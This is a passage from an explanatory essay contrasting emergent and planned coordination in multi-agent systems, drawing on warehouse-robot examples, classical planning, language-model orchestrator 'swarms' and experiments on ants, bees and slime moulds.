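# Emergent and planned coordination in multi-agent systems: how they differ and where each works

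## What emergent and planned coordination are

Coordination means that several agents fit their actions together so that the group gets something done. In emergent coordination, each agent follows rules about its immediate surroundings, and the result arises from many small actions without any agent having a description of the group's task. Ant colonies and bird flocks are the usual examples. In planned coordination, some component has a description of the whole situation and an explicit goal, and uses them to compute what each agent should do, much as an air-traffic-control centre does for aircraft. Biologists, roboticists and developers of language-model software work with both kinds, and many real systems mix them.

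### One job done twice

In an invented example, a warehouse floor is a grid of ten columns and ten rows, where (4,7) means the cell in column 4, row 7. Ten robots have to bring ten parcels to a packing desk at (1,4). In each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and a cell can hold only one robot.

In the local-rule version, every robot runs the same short program. A robot carrying a parcel heads for the desk and leaves a mark on each cell it crosses. Each mark loses a tenth of its strength per tick. A robot without a parcel heads for the nearest parcel within six cells, or, if it senses none, follows the strongest mark leading away from the desk. A blocked robot steps aside.

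Robot A starts at (2,4) and robot B at (7,4). The nearest parcel to both is P at (4,4), two cells from A and three from B, so both set off for it. After two ticks, A has the parcel and B is next to it at (5,4). The nearest remaining parcel is Q at (9,6), now six cells from B. B travels eight cells in total to reach a parcel that was four cells from its starting point.

On its way to the desk, A meets robot C head-on in row 4. Both step aside. If they choose the same side, they face each other again in the next row, like two people in a corridor. If each picks a side at random, this happens half the time, so the chance that they are still stuck after five attempts is 1 in 32.

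Meanwhile the marks build up. If each pass adds 1 to a cell's mark, a route with a loaded robot every five ticks settles at a strength of about 2.4 just after each pass, and one with a robot every twenty ticks settles at about 1.1. Empty robots drift towards the busy route, where parcels have recently been, even though no robot has counted the traffic. Each use of a route makes the next use more likely, which is positive feedback. When the parcels there run out, the mark fades, and after 22 ticks less than a tenth of it remains.

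Now suppose a central planner directs the robots on the same morning. It has a map showing all ten robots and all ten parcels, and it first assigns each robot a parcel. There are 3,628,800 possible pairings (10 × 9 × 8 and so on), but standard algorithms find the one with the least total travel without trying them all. A gets P and B gets Q, for a total of six cells travelled, compared with ten under the local rules. The planner then works out a timed route for each robot and checks that no two robots occupy the same cell at the same tick or swap neighbouring cells between ticks. It finds the clash between A and C before either has moved and sends C along row 5. Each robot receives a list of moves.

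Computer scientists call the routing half of this job multi-agent path finding. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020) define it in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* as moving a team on a graph in discrete timesteps, from start to goal locations, without collisions. The problem grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots can stand on 100 cells in about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways, and if each can move in four directions or wait, they have nearly ten million joint moves per timestep.

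Suppose B's wheel jams at (9,4) on the second tick. In the planned version, every later route through that cell is blocked, and parcel Q has no robot until the planner detects the fault and replans. Under the local rules, the other robots step around B, and one of them will probably come within six cells of Q eventually, but nobody can predict when.

### The terms

An agent, in the broad sense that covers both ants and software, is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which also requires an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt how it chooses actions. That would rule out the robots above, which follow fixed rules. The system-level task is the result wanted from the group as a whole, which here is ten parcels on the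 desk.

A local rule uses only what one agent can sense, remember or hear from its neighbours. The standard example is Boids, a simulation of flocking that the programmer Craig Reynolds wrote in 1986. Each simulated bird follows three rules, none of which refers to a flock. It steers away from neighbours that are too close, steers towards the average position of those nearby, and matches their average velocity.

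A global model is a representation of the state of the whole system. A central planner may hold the model and assign actions, or every agent may have a copy. If all ten warehouse robots had the full map and ran the same route-finding program, each would compute the same ten routes without a central planner, and the coordination would still be planned.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces in a shared environment, to which later agents respond. The fading marks in the warehouse are an example, and so are the files that software agents leave for one another. Termites mix scent into balls of mud and tend to drop them where they smell other scented mud, so heaps attract more mud and grow into pillars. Engineers have based a route-finding method, called ant colony optimisation, on the way ants use scent. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) reduces the method to three rules: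 choose a path at random, but with a bias towards strong scent and short distance; add scent to the path just taken; and let all scent evaporate a little, to keep the program from settling too early on a poor path.

Planning, in its classical form, has four parts: states, actions with preconditions and effects, a goal, and a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the goal holds. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, set out the pattern that most later planners built on. A state in their program is a list of statements in logic, such as "robot A is at (4,4)". Each action, which they call an operator, comes with a condition that must be true before it applies, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. For the warehouse one might write:

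- **pick up (robot, parcel, cell).** *Precondition:* the robot and the parcel are both at the cell, and the robot is empty. *Delete:* the parcel is at the cell; the robot is empty. *Add:* the robot holds the parcel.

To find a sequence, the program compares the goal with the present state and looks for an operator that would reduce the difference. Suppose the goal is "P is on the desk". Putting P down there would achieve it, but the precondition is that A holds P and stands at the desk, so that becomes a new, smaller goal. To hold P, A must pick it up, and to pick it up, A must be at (4,4). The chain ends at a condition that is already true, and the program can then run the steps forwards as a plan. The whole search takes place in the model. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the operator, which changes only the model, from the routine, which is the program that turns the wheels.

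STRIPS assumes that anything an operator does not list stays unchanged. This saves a lot of work, since moving a robot leaves nearly everything else in the building as it was. But if robot A shares a room with nine others, they change things that A's operators don't list. The planner must then either plan for all ten robots together or keep checking its model against the actual room. Since the 1980s, roboticists have disputed whether quick local reactions could replace such plans altogether.

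The vocabulary comes from three places. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe the puzzle he was addressing, which was that insects work as if alone while their collective activity looks coordinated. STRIPS was developed around 1970 at the Stanford Research Institute, where engineers wanted it for Shakey, a wheeled robot that found its way between rooms and pushed boxes. "Swarm intelligence" dates from 1989 and comes from work on groups of simple robots, which Beni and Wang (1993) later published in *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*. According to Şahin (2005), in *Swarm robotics*, Beni meant it as a "buzz word" for such robots, but the researchers who took it up studied social insects and optimisation.

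### Four questions inside one contrast

The warehouse makes the two approaches look like opposite ends of a line. I​n practice at least four things vary, and they vary separately:

- Who holds the task: a component of the group, someone outside it, or nobody?
- Who has global information?
- Does the system compute its decisions in advance or during the work?
- How capable is each agent?

A real warehouse can combine features of planned and emergent coordination. The Kiva system, which went into permanent use in 2006, sends robots under movable shelves to carry them to human pickers. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a central program, the Job Manager, that decides which station fills an order and which robot brings which shelf. Each robot's own software then finds its path across the grid and, if two stations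 want the same shelf, decides which to visit first. A station that requests a shelf has no record of where the shelf is. The Job Manager uses rules of thumb as orders arrive instead of looking for the best overall plan, because customers change their priorities all day, the full problem may contain hundreds of thousands of choices of storage bin, and human pickers take unpredictable amounts of time. The system therefore assigns tasks centrally, but it deliberately divides up information and makes nearly every decision during the work.

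Five cases, some real and some types, show how far the answers can come apart.

| Case | Who holds the task | Who has global information | Timing of decisions | Capability of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | No ant | No ant; scent trails keep a partial record | During the work | Low |
| Central planner for ten warehouse robots | The planner | The planner | In advance, and again after a disturbance | Low; robots follow a list |
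| Robots with local rules compiled from a blueprint | The compiler, before work starts | The compiler knows the finished building; no robot sees the whole site | Rules in advance, moves during the work | Low to moderate |
| Agents that learned local rules from a shared reward | The training process, through the reward | The reward depends on the group's result; each agent senses its own part | Rules in training, moves during the work | Anything from simple to high |
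| Orchestrator with language-model workers | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, largely through workers' reports | Mostly during the work | High |

Compiled and learned rules are hard to classify. An observer on the building site would see robots reacting to what is in front of them, much as termites do. But someone held the task earlier, when the compiler turned the blueprint into rules or the designers chose the reward. Whoever wrote the marks-and-parcels program above also knew what it was for. "No agent holds the task" therefore describes the group while it works, wherever its rules came from.

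Leonard and Levin (2022) point out in *Collective intelligence as a public good* that when natural selection acts on a whole system, it favours certain global patterns and can do so only by shaping the local rules that produce them. Ants' local rules were shaped in this way. Training against a shared reward works similarly, except that people choose the reward and can write it down.

A system can also decentralize control while its agents share information. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a web-research group with no permanent leader. Three separately trained copies of one small language model bid for the next turn. One can only search, one can only open pages, and one can only find text within a page, but all three see the same conversation.

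Rahman and colleagues compared components of different capability directly by writing Boids twice, once as ordinary code and once with a language model computing each bird's response to each rule. Running three birds for five steps in 30 trials took the language model version 1,350 prompts and about 1,054 seconds. The ordinary code took 3.5 seconds, and its birds were better at staying together and keeping their distance. So few birds and steps are weak evidence about flocks, but the comparison does show that a far more capable component can compute a local rule without changing who holds the task or improving the result. The prompts gave the positions of the other birds and asked for a response to those within a set radius, so the rule was local by instruction and not because the birds' sensing was limited.

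### What products called "swarms" are

The word "swarm" usually stands for many similar agents under local rules. Products often use it for the last row of the table, where what remains of the older meaning is mainly that many agents run at once. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the Chinese company's Kimi models, describes an orchestrator that splits up a request, creates up to 300 workers and collects their results. The page compares it to a football coach who sees the whole field. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for such orchestrators, defines an "Agent Swarm" as having a single orchestrator that plans, creates workers, coordinates them and writes the final answer. At each step, the orchestrator observes the global state and picks an action, such as creating a worker with a given role, model, set of tools and piece of the context.

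Moonshot AI also advertises that no person designs the roles or the workflow, which may sound like emergence. The orchestrator learned to assign work by trial and error. Its reward, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives it, is

r<sub>perf</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>finish</sub>

where the terms score the quality of the result, real parallel work and the share of subtasks completed. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> shrink as training goes on, so that in the end mainly the result counts. The workers do not change at all during training. All the learning goes into the central planner, and this is planned coordination whose planner nobody wrote by hand.

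The orchestrator's model may be less global than the football comparison suggests. Kimi's workers keep their own notes and report only key conclusions to the orchestrator. This spares it from reading too much text, but its plans can only be as good as those summaries allow. In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues deliberately hide part of the task context from the orchestrator so that it has to delegate.

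Some systems called swarms do lack a central controller. OpenAI's Swarm, an educational framework from 2024, has no orchestrator. Each agent works until another seems better suited, then hands over control. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the resulting path as emerging from these separate decisions. But only one agent has control at a time, unlike in an ant colony, where many ants act at once.

### Collective intelligence and how to measure it

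Leonard and Levin tie "collective intelligence" to performance, while others use the term loosely for any group that does something clever. They take what the group achieves, subtract what its members could achieve on their own, and account for the costs of working together. The gain comes from exchanging information and other resources and from coordinating. The costs include energy, attention, communication and hesitation. In one of their examples, robots are so ready to give way to each other that they all stop.

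Their related measure compares the two approaches directly by taking the difference between what a system achieves with central control and without it. For robots A and B, the planner saved four cells of travel. A fair comparison would subtract the resources needed to collect every position, compute the routes and send them out, and would include some mornings with a jammed wheel.

"Performance" needs a definition for each job, and the choice of definition can decide the outcome. For robots that monitor an area, Leonard and Levin suggest the total distance between locations and the robots that watch them, where a lower total is better. For a group that must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, they use regret, the reward lost by trying options other than the best one. For a group that might or might not end up cooperating, they propose the size of the region of attraction, which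 is the set of starting conditions that lead to cooperation. This measures reliability more than output, since a group could have high output in one good run and still have a small region of attraction.

With language models the costs are mostly computation, and a team that spends ten times as much as a single agent ought to do better even if its members never exchange a useful word. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose a ratio they call collaboration gain:

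Γ = Φ<sub>M</sub> / Φ<sub>S</sub>

Here Φ<sub>M</sub> is the team's performance and Φ<sub>S</sub> is the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget. There is a gain from collaboration only if Γ is above 1. Suppose a single agent solves 45 problems out of 100, and a team with five times the budget solves 60, a third more. If the single agent solves 62 when it gets the same fivefold budget for retries and checks, Γ is 60/62, or about 0.97, so collaboration brought no gain.

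When ants drag home an insect that no ant could move alone, Φ<sub>S</sub> is zero, so the ratio Γ has no value, while the difference that Leonard and Levin use still works. The ratio also depends heavily on how much effort went into the single agent, and published comparisons often do not match budgets or even models. In SwarmBench, the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 over eight kinds of task, and the best single agent averaged 24.4. But Gao and colleagues took their single agents from the pool of smaller models that served as workers, so the gap combines the effect of teamwork with the effect of using a stronger model as orchestrator.

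## Experiments with ants, bees and slime moulds

Argentine ants leave a scent, called a trail pheromone, where they walk, and they turn towards it when they come across it. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), working in Brussels, tested how much a colony can achieve with this habit alone. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, they connected a nest to a food source by a bridge that splits into two branches and joins up again. An ant arriving at the fork has to pick a branch, and it can sense only the ground just ahead.

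### A bridge with two branches

In the simplest version, which Deneubourg and colleagues published in 1990, the two branches have the same length. At first the ants use both about equally, but after a while nearly all of them are on one. A short formula describes how this happens:

P(A) = (k + A)<sup>n</sup> / [(k + A)<sup>n</sup> + (k + B)<sup>n</sup>]

A and B are the numbers of ants that have already crossed each branch, which stand in for the amount of scent. P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. The constant k sets how many crossings are needed before scent has much effect, and n sets how strongly the ants respond to a difference in scent between the branches. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fit the Argentine ant.

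After a single crossing of branch A, the next ant takes A with probability 0.52, barely better than even. After 30 crossings of A and 20 of the other branch, the probability is 50² / (50² + 40²), or 0.61. After 100 and 20, it is 0.90. Because of this positive feedback, small chance differences in the first few minutes decide which branch the ants end up favouring.

The exponent n affects whether one branch takes over. Suppose 600 ants have taken A and 400 have taken B. If n were 1, the next ant would take A with probability 0.60, the same as A's share so far, and the traffic would stay at about 60 to 40. With n at 2, the probability is 0.69, so A's share keeps growing until B is almost empty.

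When one branch is twice as long as the other, the colony usually settles on the short one. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports this result in most of 14 runs. No ant has to compare the branches, because the shorter travel time lets scent build up faster on the short one. If the short branch takes ten seconds to cross, the long one takes twenty, and five ants set out on each, the first five reach the food after ten seconds. If they turn back at once, they find five ants' worth of scent on the short branch at the far fork and none on the long one, so each takes the short branch home with probability 0.61. Those that do are the first back at the nest, where they add a second layer of scent before any ant has returned by the long branch.

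Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, also choose the shorter of two paths, but by a different mechanism. They compared mathematical models with their experiments and found that marking the trail in both directions contributed much less to this choice than U-turns by ants that gave up partway.

So the choice of a short path does not reveal which rule the ants follow, and the formula above has the same weakness. Researchers fitted it to what whole colonies did on bridges, without measuring how any single ant responds to scent. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, went back to the individuals. They filmed ants exploring an empty arena in 12 trials, collected about 600,000 short pieces of movement, and estimated the scent at each spot from the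 number of ants that had already passed. An ant's average turn depended on

(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the amounts of scent just ahead on the left and the right. With 30 units on the left and 20 on the right, the result is 0.2, and the ant turns left by about a fifth of its maximum of roughly 35 degrees. With 300 and 200 units it turns by the same amount.

This response is proportional, like the formula with n = 1, and should be too weak to make all the ants leave one branch. But ants also make large random errors in direction. An ant whose preferred turn is 7 degrees to the left, with a typical error of 35 degrees, ends up heading left about 58% of the time, and this percentage rises along an S-shaped curve as the preferred turn gets larger. Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that a proportional response with such errors produces a curve like the one from the bridge experiments,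 and their simulated ants formed trails. They had to estimate the amount of pheromone because it is invisible, but the result held when they assumed that it evaporated with a half-life of 30 minutes.

### Lock-in and evaporation

The bridge experiment also provided the standard example of lock-in. In 18 more runs that Bonabeau and colleagues describe, the colony had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes. The experimenters then added a branch half as long, but the ants kept using the long one.

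This follows from the choice rule. If 200 ants have crossed the long branch by the time the short one opens, the next ant takes the short one with probability 20² / (20² + 220²), or less than 1 in 100. The few ants that do take it leave a little scent, while the rest add far more to the old trail. The ants follow the same rule here as in the runs where the colony found the shortcut.

Evaporation works against this by making old crossings count for less. To see how much, suppose that ten ants cross the bridge each minute, that each leaves one unit of scent, and that the two branches are equally long. The total amount of scent, N, then settles at a level that depends on how fast it evaporates. If the choice rule applies to scent in place of crossings, and n is 2, the share s of ants that still use the neglected branch satisfies

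s(1 − s) = (k / N)²

With a half-life of 30 minutes, N is about 433 and s is about 0.2%. With a half-life of five minutes, N is about 72 and s is 8%, so some ants keep testing the other branch. Because s(1 − s) can never be more than a quarter, the equation has no solution when N is below 40. If scent evaporates that fast, the colony never chooses a branch, and the ants stay evenly split between the two. Lasting scent lets the colony agree on a path but also keeps it from leaving a bad one.

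Argentine ants' scent trails act as a long-lasting memory of a route. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, the scent fades too slowly for the colony to switch to a shortcut that appears later. Engineers who borrowed the method for ant colony optimisation had to make the scent evaporate faster than is biologically plausible.

Real colonies can reverse some bad choices. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* (2024) reports two field experiments in which researchers attached bridges to busy trails of Argentine ants, with more than 100 ants passing each minute, and let the ants establish a new trail to sugar water. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with a sweet but poisonous bait, the ants abandoned the trail. This differs from the earlier bridge experiment, perhaps because an ant on the long branch still reaches good food, so nothing around it indicates that it made a mistake.

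### A slime mould and the Tokyo railways

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* also combines reinforcement with decay. It is a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food and then withdraws into a network of tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen and carry still more, while tubes that carry little shrink and disappear.

Atsushi Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, placed 36 pieces of food at the positions of cities around Tokyo and the slime mould at the position of Tokyo itself. In about a day, it connected them in a network that resembled the region's railways. The two networks had a similar total length for their size and a similar average distance between cities, but the railway tolerated the loss of a link better.

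The experimenters did much of the planning. They decided which places to connect and where to start, and in some runs they shone light, which the slime mould avoids, on areas that stood for mountains and water. They also chose the three measures and the railway for comparison. The slime mould found a good way to link the points they had picked, and Tero and colleagues turned the tube rule into a program for designing networks. Railway engineers, unlike the slime mould, also had to decide which towns would get a station.

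### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

A honeybee colony that has outgrown its hive divides. The queen leaves with several thousand workers, which cluster on a branch while a few hundred of them, the scouts, look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length tell other scouts where to fly. They inspect the site and may dance for it too. Good sites get more dancing, so support for them grows faster. Every scout also stops dancing after a while, even for a good site, so support fades unless other scouts renew it, much as an ant's pheromone trail evaporates unless other ants reinforce it.

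A bee swarm eventually has to take off together for one site. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested two explanations of how scouts know when to start preparing the swarm for takeoff. Scouts might wait for a consensus, in which all the dancers advertise the same site, or for a quorum, a minimum number of scouts at one site regardless of what the dancers are doing.

The two biologists took four swarms of about 7,500 bees each to Appledore Island in Maine, which has few trees and few natural nest holes, and set out two nest boxes 250 metres from the swarm. Observers in dark huts counted the scouts in each box through a glass wall. A camera recorded the dances, and microphones inside the cluster picked up piping, the sound scouts make to get the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

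Piping began when at least 10 to 15 scouts were at one of the boxes. It did not require a consensus among the dancers, since in the third swarm it started twice while they were split almost evenly. A consensus was not sufficient either. In the fourth swarm, nearly all the dances were for one box from the beginning, yet piping started when about 20 bees were there, stopped when the number fell to about 10, and then started and stopped again in the same way before the final take-off.

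Seeley and Visscher's evidence for the quorum is a close correlation, because they did not vary the number of bees at a box to see whether piping followed. Pratt and colleagues had already run a stronger test in ants, in which they varied the number of ants in a new nest and found a threshold of about 9 to 17.

A scout can sense a quorum quickly and easily by judging how crowded a site is while it is there. To check for a consensus, it would have to walk over the whole cluster and count the dances. If the swarm needed a consensus, one dissenting scout could also delay the move while the swarm used up its food and sat in the rain. But a swarm that relies on a quorum can take off before its scouts agree. On its second day, the third swarm took off with plenty of scouts still at both boxes. The cloud of bees split around a building, moved about 40 metres towards one box and came back. It completed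 the journey about an hour later. In the 1950s, the German biologist Martin Lindauer had seen 2 of 19 swarms take off divided, and one of them lost its queen.

When two sites are equally good, support could grow at both until the swarm is stuck or splits. Seeley, Visscher, Schlegel and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts interfere with one another's dances. A scout gives a stop signal by butting a dancer with its head and buzzing for about a fifth of a second. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after their first. In recordings of three more swarms, the signals came mostly near the ends of dances, even long ones, as one would expect if they were causing the dances to end.

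For the main experiment, the researchers gave two swarms, one after the other, a choice between two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. These signals came from at least 46 and 14 bees respectively, so a few aggressive individuals do not explain the difference. Once piping had begun, dancers received similar numbers from each group, 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own. By then, any dance keeps scouts away from a swarm that is about to leave.

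In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals while the swarm was deciding, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. Nobody knows how a scout tells which site a dancer is advertising. It may read the dance or smell the site on the dancer.

Biologists call this cross-inhibition, because each group of supporters suppresses the other. Suppose there are 22 pink dancers and 18 yellow ones, and every meeting between the two colours is equally likely to silence either bee, so both sides lose about the same number. If each side loses four per round, 18 pink and 14 yellow dancers remain after the first round, and 14 and 10 after the second. Pink's lead is still four, but it has grown from 22% to 40% of yellow's total. If each side then recruits in proportion to its size, pink's lead grows.

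Seeley and colleagues derived equations for the average behaviour of the scouts and compared three versions. In the first, scouts persuade each other to switch directly from one site to the other. In the second, they give stop signals to any dancer they meet. In the third, they aim these signals mainly at dancers for the other site, as the real scouts did. With two equal sites, the first two versions end in a stable deadlock with half the scouts on each side. In the third, the deadlock breaks if scouts signal often enough. The swarm then picks one of the two sites at random, or the better site if the difference in quality is large enough.

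The behaviour is well documented, but the claim that it prevents deadlock rests on the model, because Seeley and colleagues did not test whether a swarm without stop signals gets stuck. They also studied a choice that a swarm makes once, whereas foraging bees choose among nectar sources that keep changing. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (2019) models foraging under these conditions and suggests that the form of inhibition strongly affects how well a colony keeps up with the changes.

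### When one ant does better than a colony

None of this shows that a group decides better than its members would alone. Testing that requires giving a colony and a lone insect the same choice, which is possible with house-hunting ants of the species *Temnothorax rugatulus*. These ants prefer dark nests. A scout that likes a site leads one nestmate there, who may then fetch another. Scouts start recruiting sooner for a better site. When enough ants have gathered at a site, they switch from leading nestmates to carrying the rest of the colony there.

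Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, offered whole colonies and isolated ants a choice of two nests. One was always dark, and the other ranged from slightly brighter to glaring. When the two were nearly the same brightness, colonies chose the darker nest more often than single ants did. When the difference was large, single ants did better. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that single ants were right 90% of the time on the easiest choices, while colonies never did better than 80%.

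When nests look alike, a lone ant's judgement is unreliable. A colony combines the judgements of many ants, so one ant's mistake has little effect, and positive feedback turns a slight overall preference into a clear majority.

When the choice is easy, a lone ant visits both nests and sees which is darker. In a colony, many ants see only one nest, and the colony moves to whichever site reaches a quorum first. Suppose the quorum is ten ants, and the number of ants grows by 90% in each round of recruitment at a very good site and by 30% at a poor one. Starting from one ant, the good site reaches the quorum in about four rounds and the poor one in about nine. The colony will therefore move to the poor site if its scouts find the good one more than about five rounds after the poor one. This is the same lock-in as in the bridge experiment, except that the quorum makes it final. As Sasaki told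 Yong, the ants at the bad site have no information that the better one exists.

The lone ants may be an imperfect baseline. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (2018), a later study of the same species, points out that workers rarely make decisions alone and did not evolve to do so. They might be worse at it than a solitary insect, although this makes their win on the easy choices more surprising.

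*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) lists several other comparisons that favour the colony. Having too many options impairs single ants but not colonies. The same is true of decoys, which are inferior extra options that change how an animal ranks the others. Single ants also take longer to move when two nests are similar, while colonies take less time. In the study's own experiments, colonies had to weigh three nest features at once, and the features affected how accurately they chose but not how long they took. The experiments did not test lone ants on the same task, so they do not retest the 2013 result.

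### Ants and people with the same load

Longhorn crazy ants work in groups to carry large pieces of food home, much as people do to move furniture. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, December 2024) describes an experiment that used this shared ability to test both species on the same puzzle. They had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only if it is turned in a particular sequence, and the move that looks best at the start is wrong. The ants' load smelled of food, and their nest was on the far side.

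The ants worked alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 and in groups of 26, with a load and maze scaled up to match. Some human groups could talk. Others could not speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on their handles, as ants do through the load. These groups also wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024).

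Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* collects the results. The figures for ants and people measure somewhat different things, because those for ants allow for many more attempts.

| Solvers | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very rarely |
| About 7 ants | About half the time, eventually |
| About 80 ants | Always, given enough attempts |
| Single people | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
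| Groups of people who could not talk | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

Acting as a group made the ants more persistent. In a simulation that closely matched their performance, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. With 80 ants, no newcomer can change the direction alone, so the load moves smoothly and, when it hits a wall, slides along it until it reaches an opening. The group has a short-term memory of where it was heading, which no single ant has. Small groups keep changing direction and get trapped in dead ends.

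Too much persistence would also be a problem. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion alone would leave ants stuck in cul-de-sacs, and that individuals who know the way free them. Popular Science reports further experiments from his group in which larger teams of ants again managed harder loads than smaller ones.

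A person working alone is the closest thing here to a central planner, able to picture the maze, try out moves mentally and reject the hopeless ones before touching the load. Twenty people who can only pull on handles each have their own picture of the maze and no way to compare them. The force meters showed that a few people pulled first, their combined pull worked like a majority vote, and everyone else then followed. These groups reached a consensus quickly, often on a move that looked obvious but was wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own view in favour of what they expected the others to choose.

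Talking restored most of the lost performance, but groups spent tens of seconds in discussion before they moved anything and ended up only slightly ahead of single people. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* gives a less favourable account, in which a talking group did about as well as its average member. The groups seem to have been poor at recognising which members were good at the puzzle.

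On average, people did better than ants, and only the best groups of ants overtook the worst human solvers, although reports of this work tended to say that ants had beaten people. Comparing individuals with groups of the same species is more informative. Ants went from almost certain failure alone to certain success in groups, because each ant's rule depends only on the force the others exert on the load. Working in a group could hurt people more, because a person solves the puzzle well by planning, and a plan is hard to share by pulling on the load.

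### Army ants that walk in a circle

In 1944, the American psychologist T. C. Schneirla described army ants in Panama that walked in a circle until most of them died. Rain had cut them off from the rest of their colony. Army ants are nearly blind and find their way by following scent and the ants in front. On an ordinary raid this keeps thousands of them together, because the column has a nest at one end and fresh ground at the other. In Schneirla's group, the leading ants came across the trail of those at the back, so the column closed into a ring and each lap added more scent to the trail.

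Every army ant in the ring was still working and following its rule. If one had collapsed, the others would have walked around it, so the group was robust in the usual sense, but this robustness also kept the ring going. A planner with even a crude map would have noticed that the column was passing the same place again. The ants' only record of where they had been was the scent, and their rule was to follow it. Crazy ants stuck in a corner get new information whenever another ant grabs the load and pulls towards the nest, but the army ants were cut off from any nestmate that could have led them out.

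### What natural selection had already done

Schneirla's ants died because their rule was badly suited to the situation they met. Such cases are rare in nature, since ants and bees have had millions of years to adapt to the problems they usually face. Seeley and Visscher suggest that natural selection tuned the size of the bees' quorum to balance speed against accuracy. It presumably did something similar for the lifetime of a trail and the few seconds for which a crazy ant pulls towards the nest. Biologists observe the rules that survived but have no count of those that failed, so successful colonies are little guide to how often a new set of local rules would work, or how long it would take someone to find a good one.

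The tasks are also few, and they recur. An Argentine ant colony looks for food every day and can't be assigned an unrelated task. Experimenters choose puzzles to suit the animals. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends that puzzles for comparing individuals with groups should be natural and ecologically relevant at every group size. This is sensible for understanding ants, but it means that the animals already have a rule that roughly fits the puzzle. Sliding along walls, for example, works well in the maze with the T-shaped load, but 80 ants would presumably have persisted with it just as much in a maze where it worked badly.

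These colonies also have few conflicts of interest. Workers rarely have offspring, so they gain little by working against the colony. A scout bee, for example, gains nothing by dancing for a bad site. Feinerman attributes much of the crazy ants' success to their common interests. The same rules could work much worse among agents that benefit from misleading each other.

Nobody can give an ant colony a central planner and measure how much faster it finds the short branch, so Leonard and Levin's difference between performance with and without central control cannot be calculated for ants or bees. Lone ants and lone people are useful baselines for what a single agent can do, but they don't show what the same group could do if something directed it.

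## What theory says about planning centrally and deciding locally

Theorists can compare central planning and local decision-making on the same task, which biologists cannot do with ants. They define the task, then work out how well it could be done by a planner that knows everything or by agents that each know a little, and how much computing each approach would take.

### The cost of computing a plan

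No planner can search all of the roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements of the ten warehouse robots. But a problem with many possible solutions isn't necessarily hard, since the planner could find the best pairing of robots and parcels without trying every pairing. Complexity theorists study whether a problem has such a shortcut that works for every instance. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube.

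Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for even deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists, and most theorists believe there is none. Bylander showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

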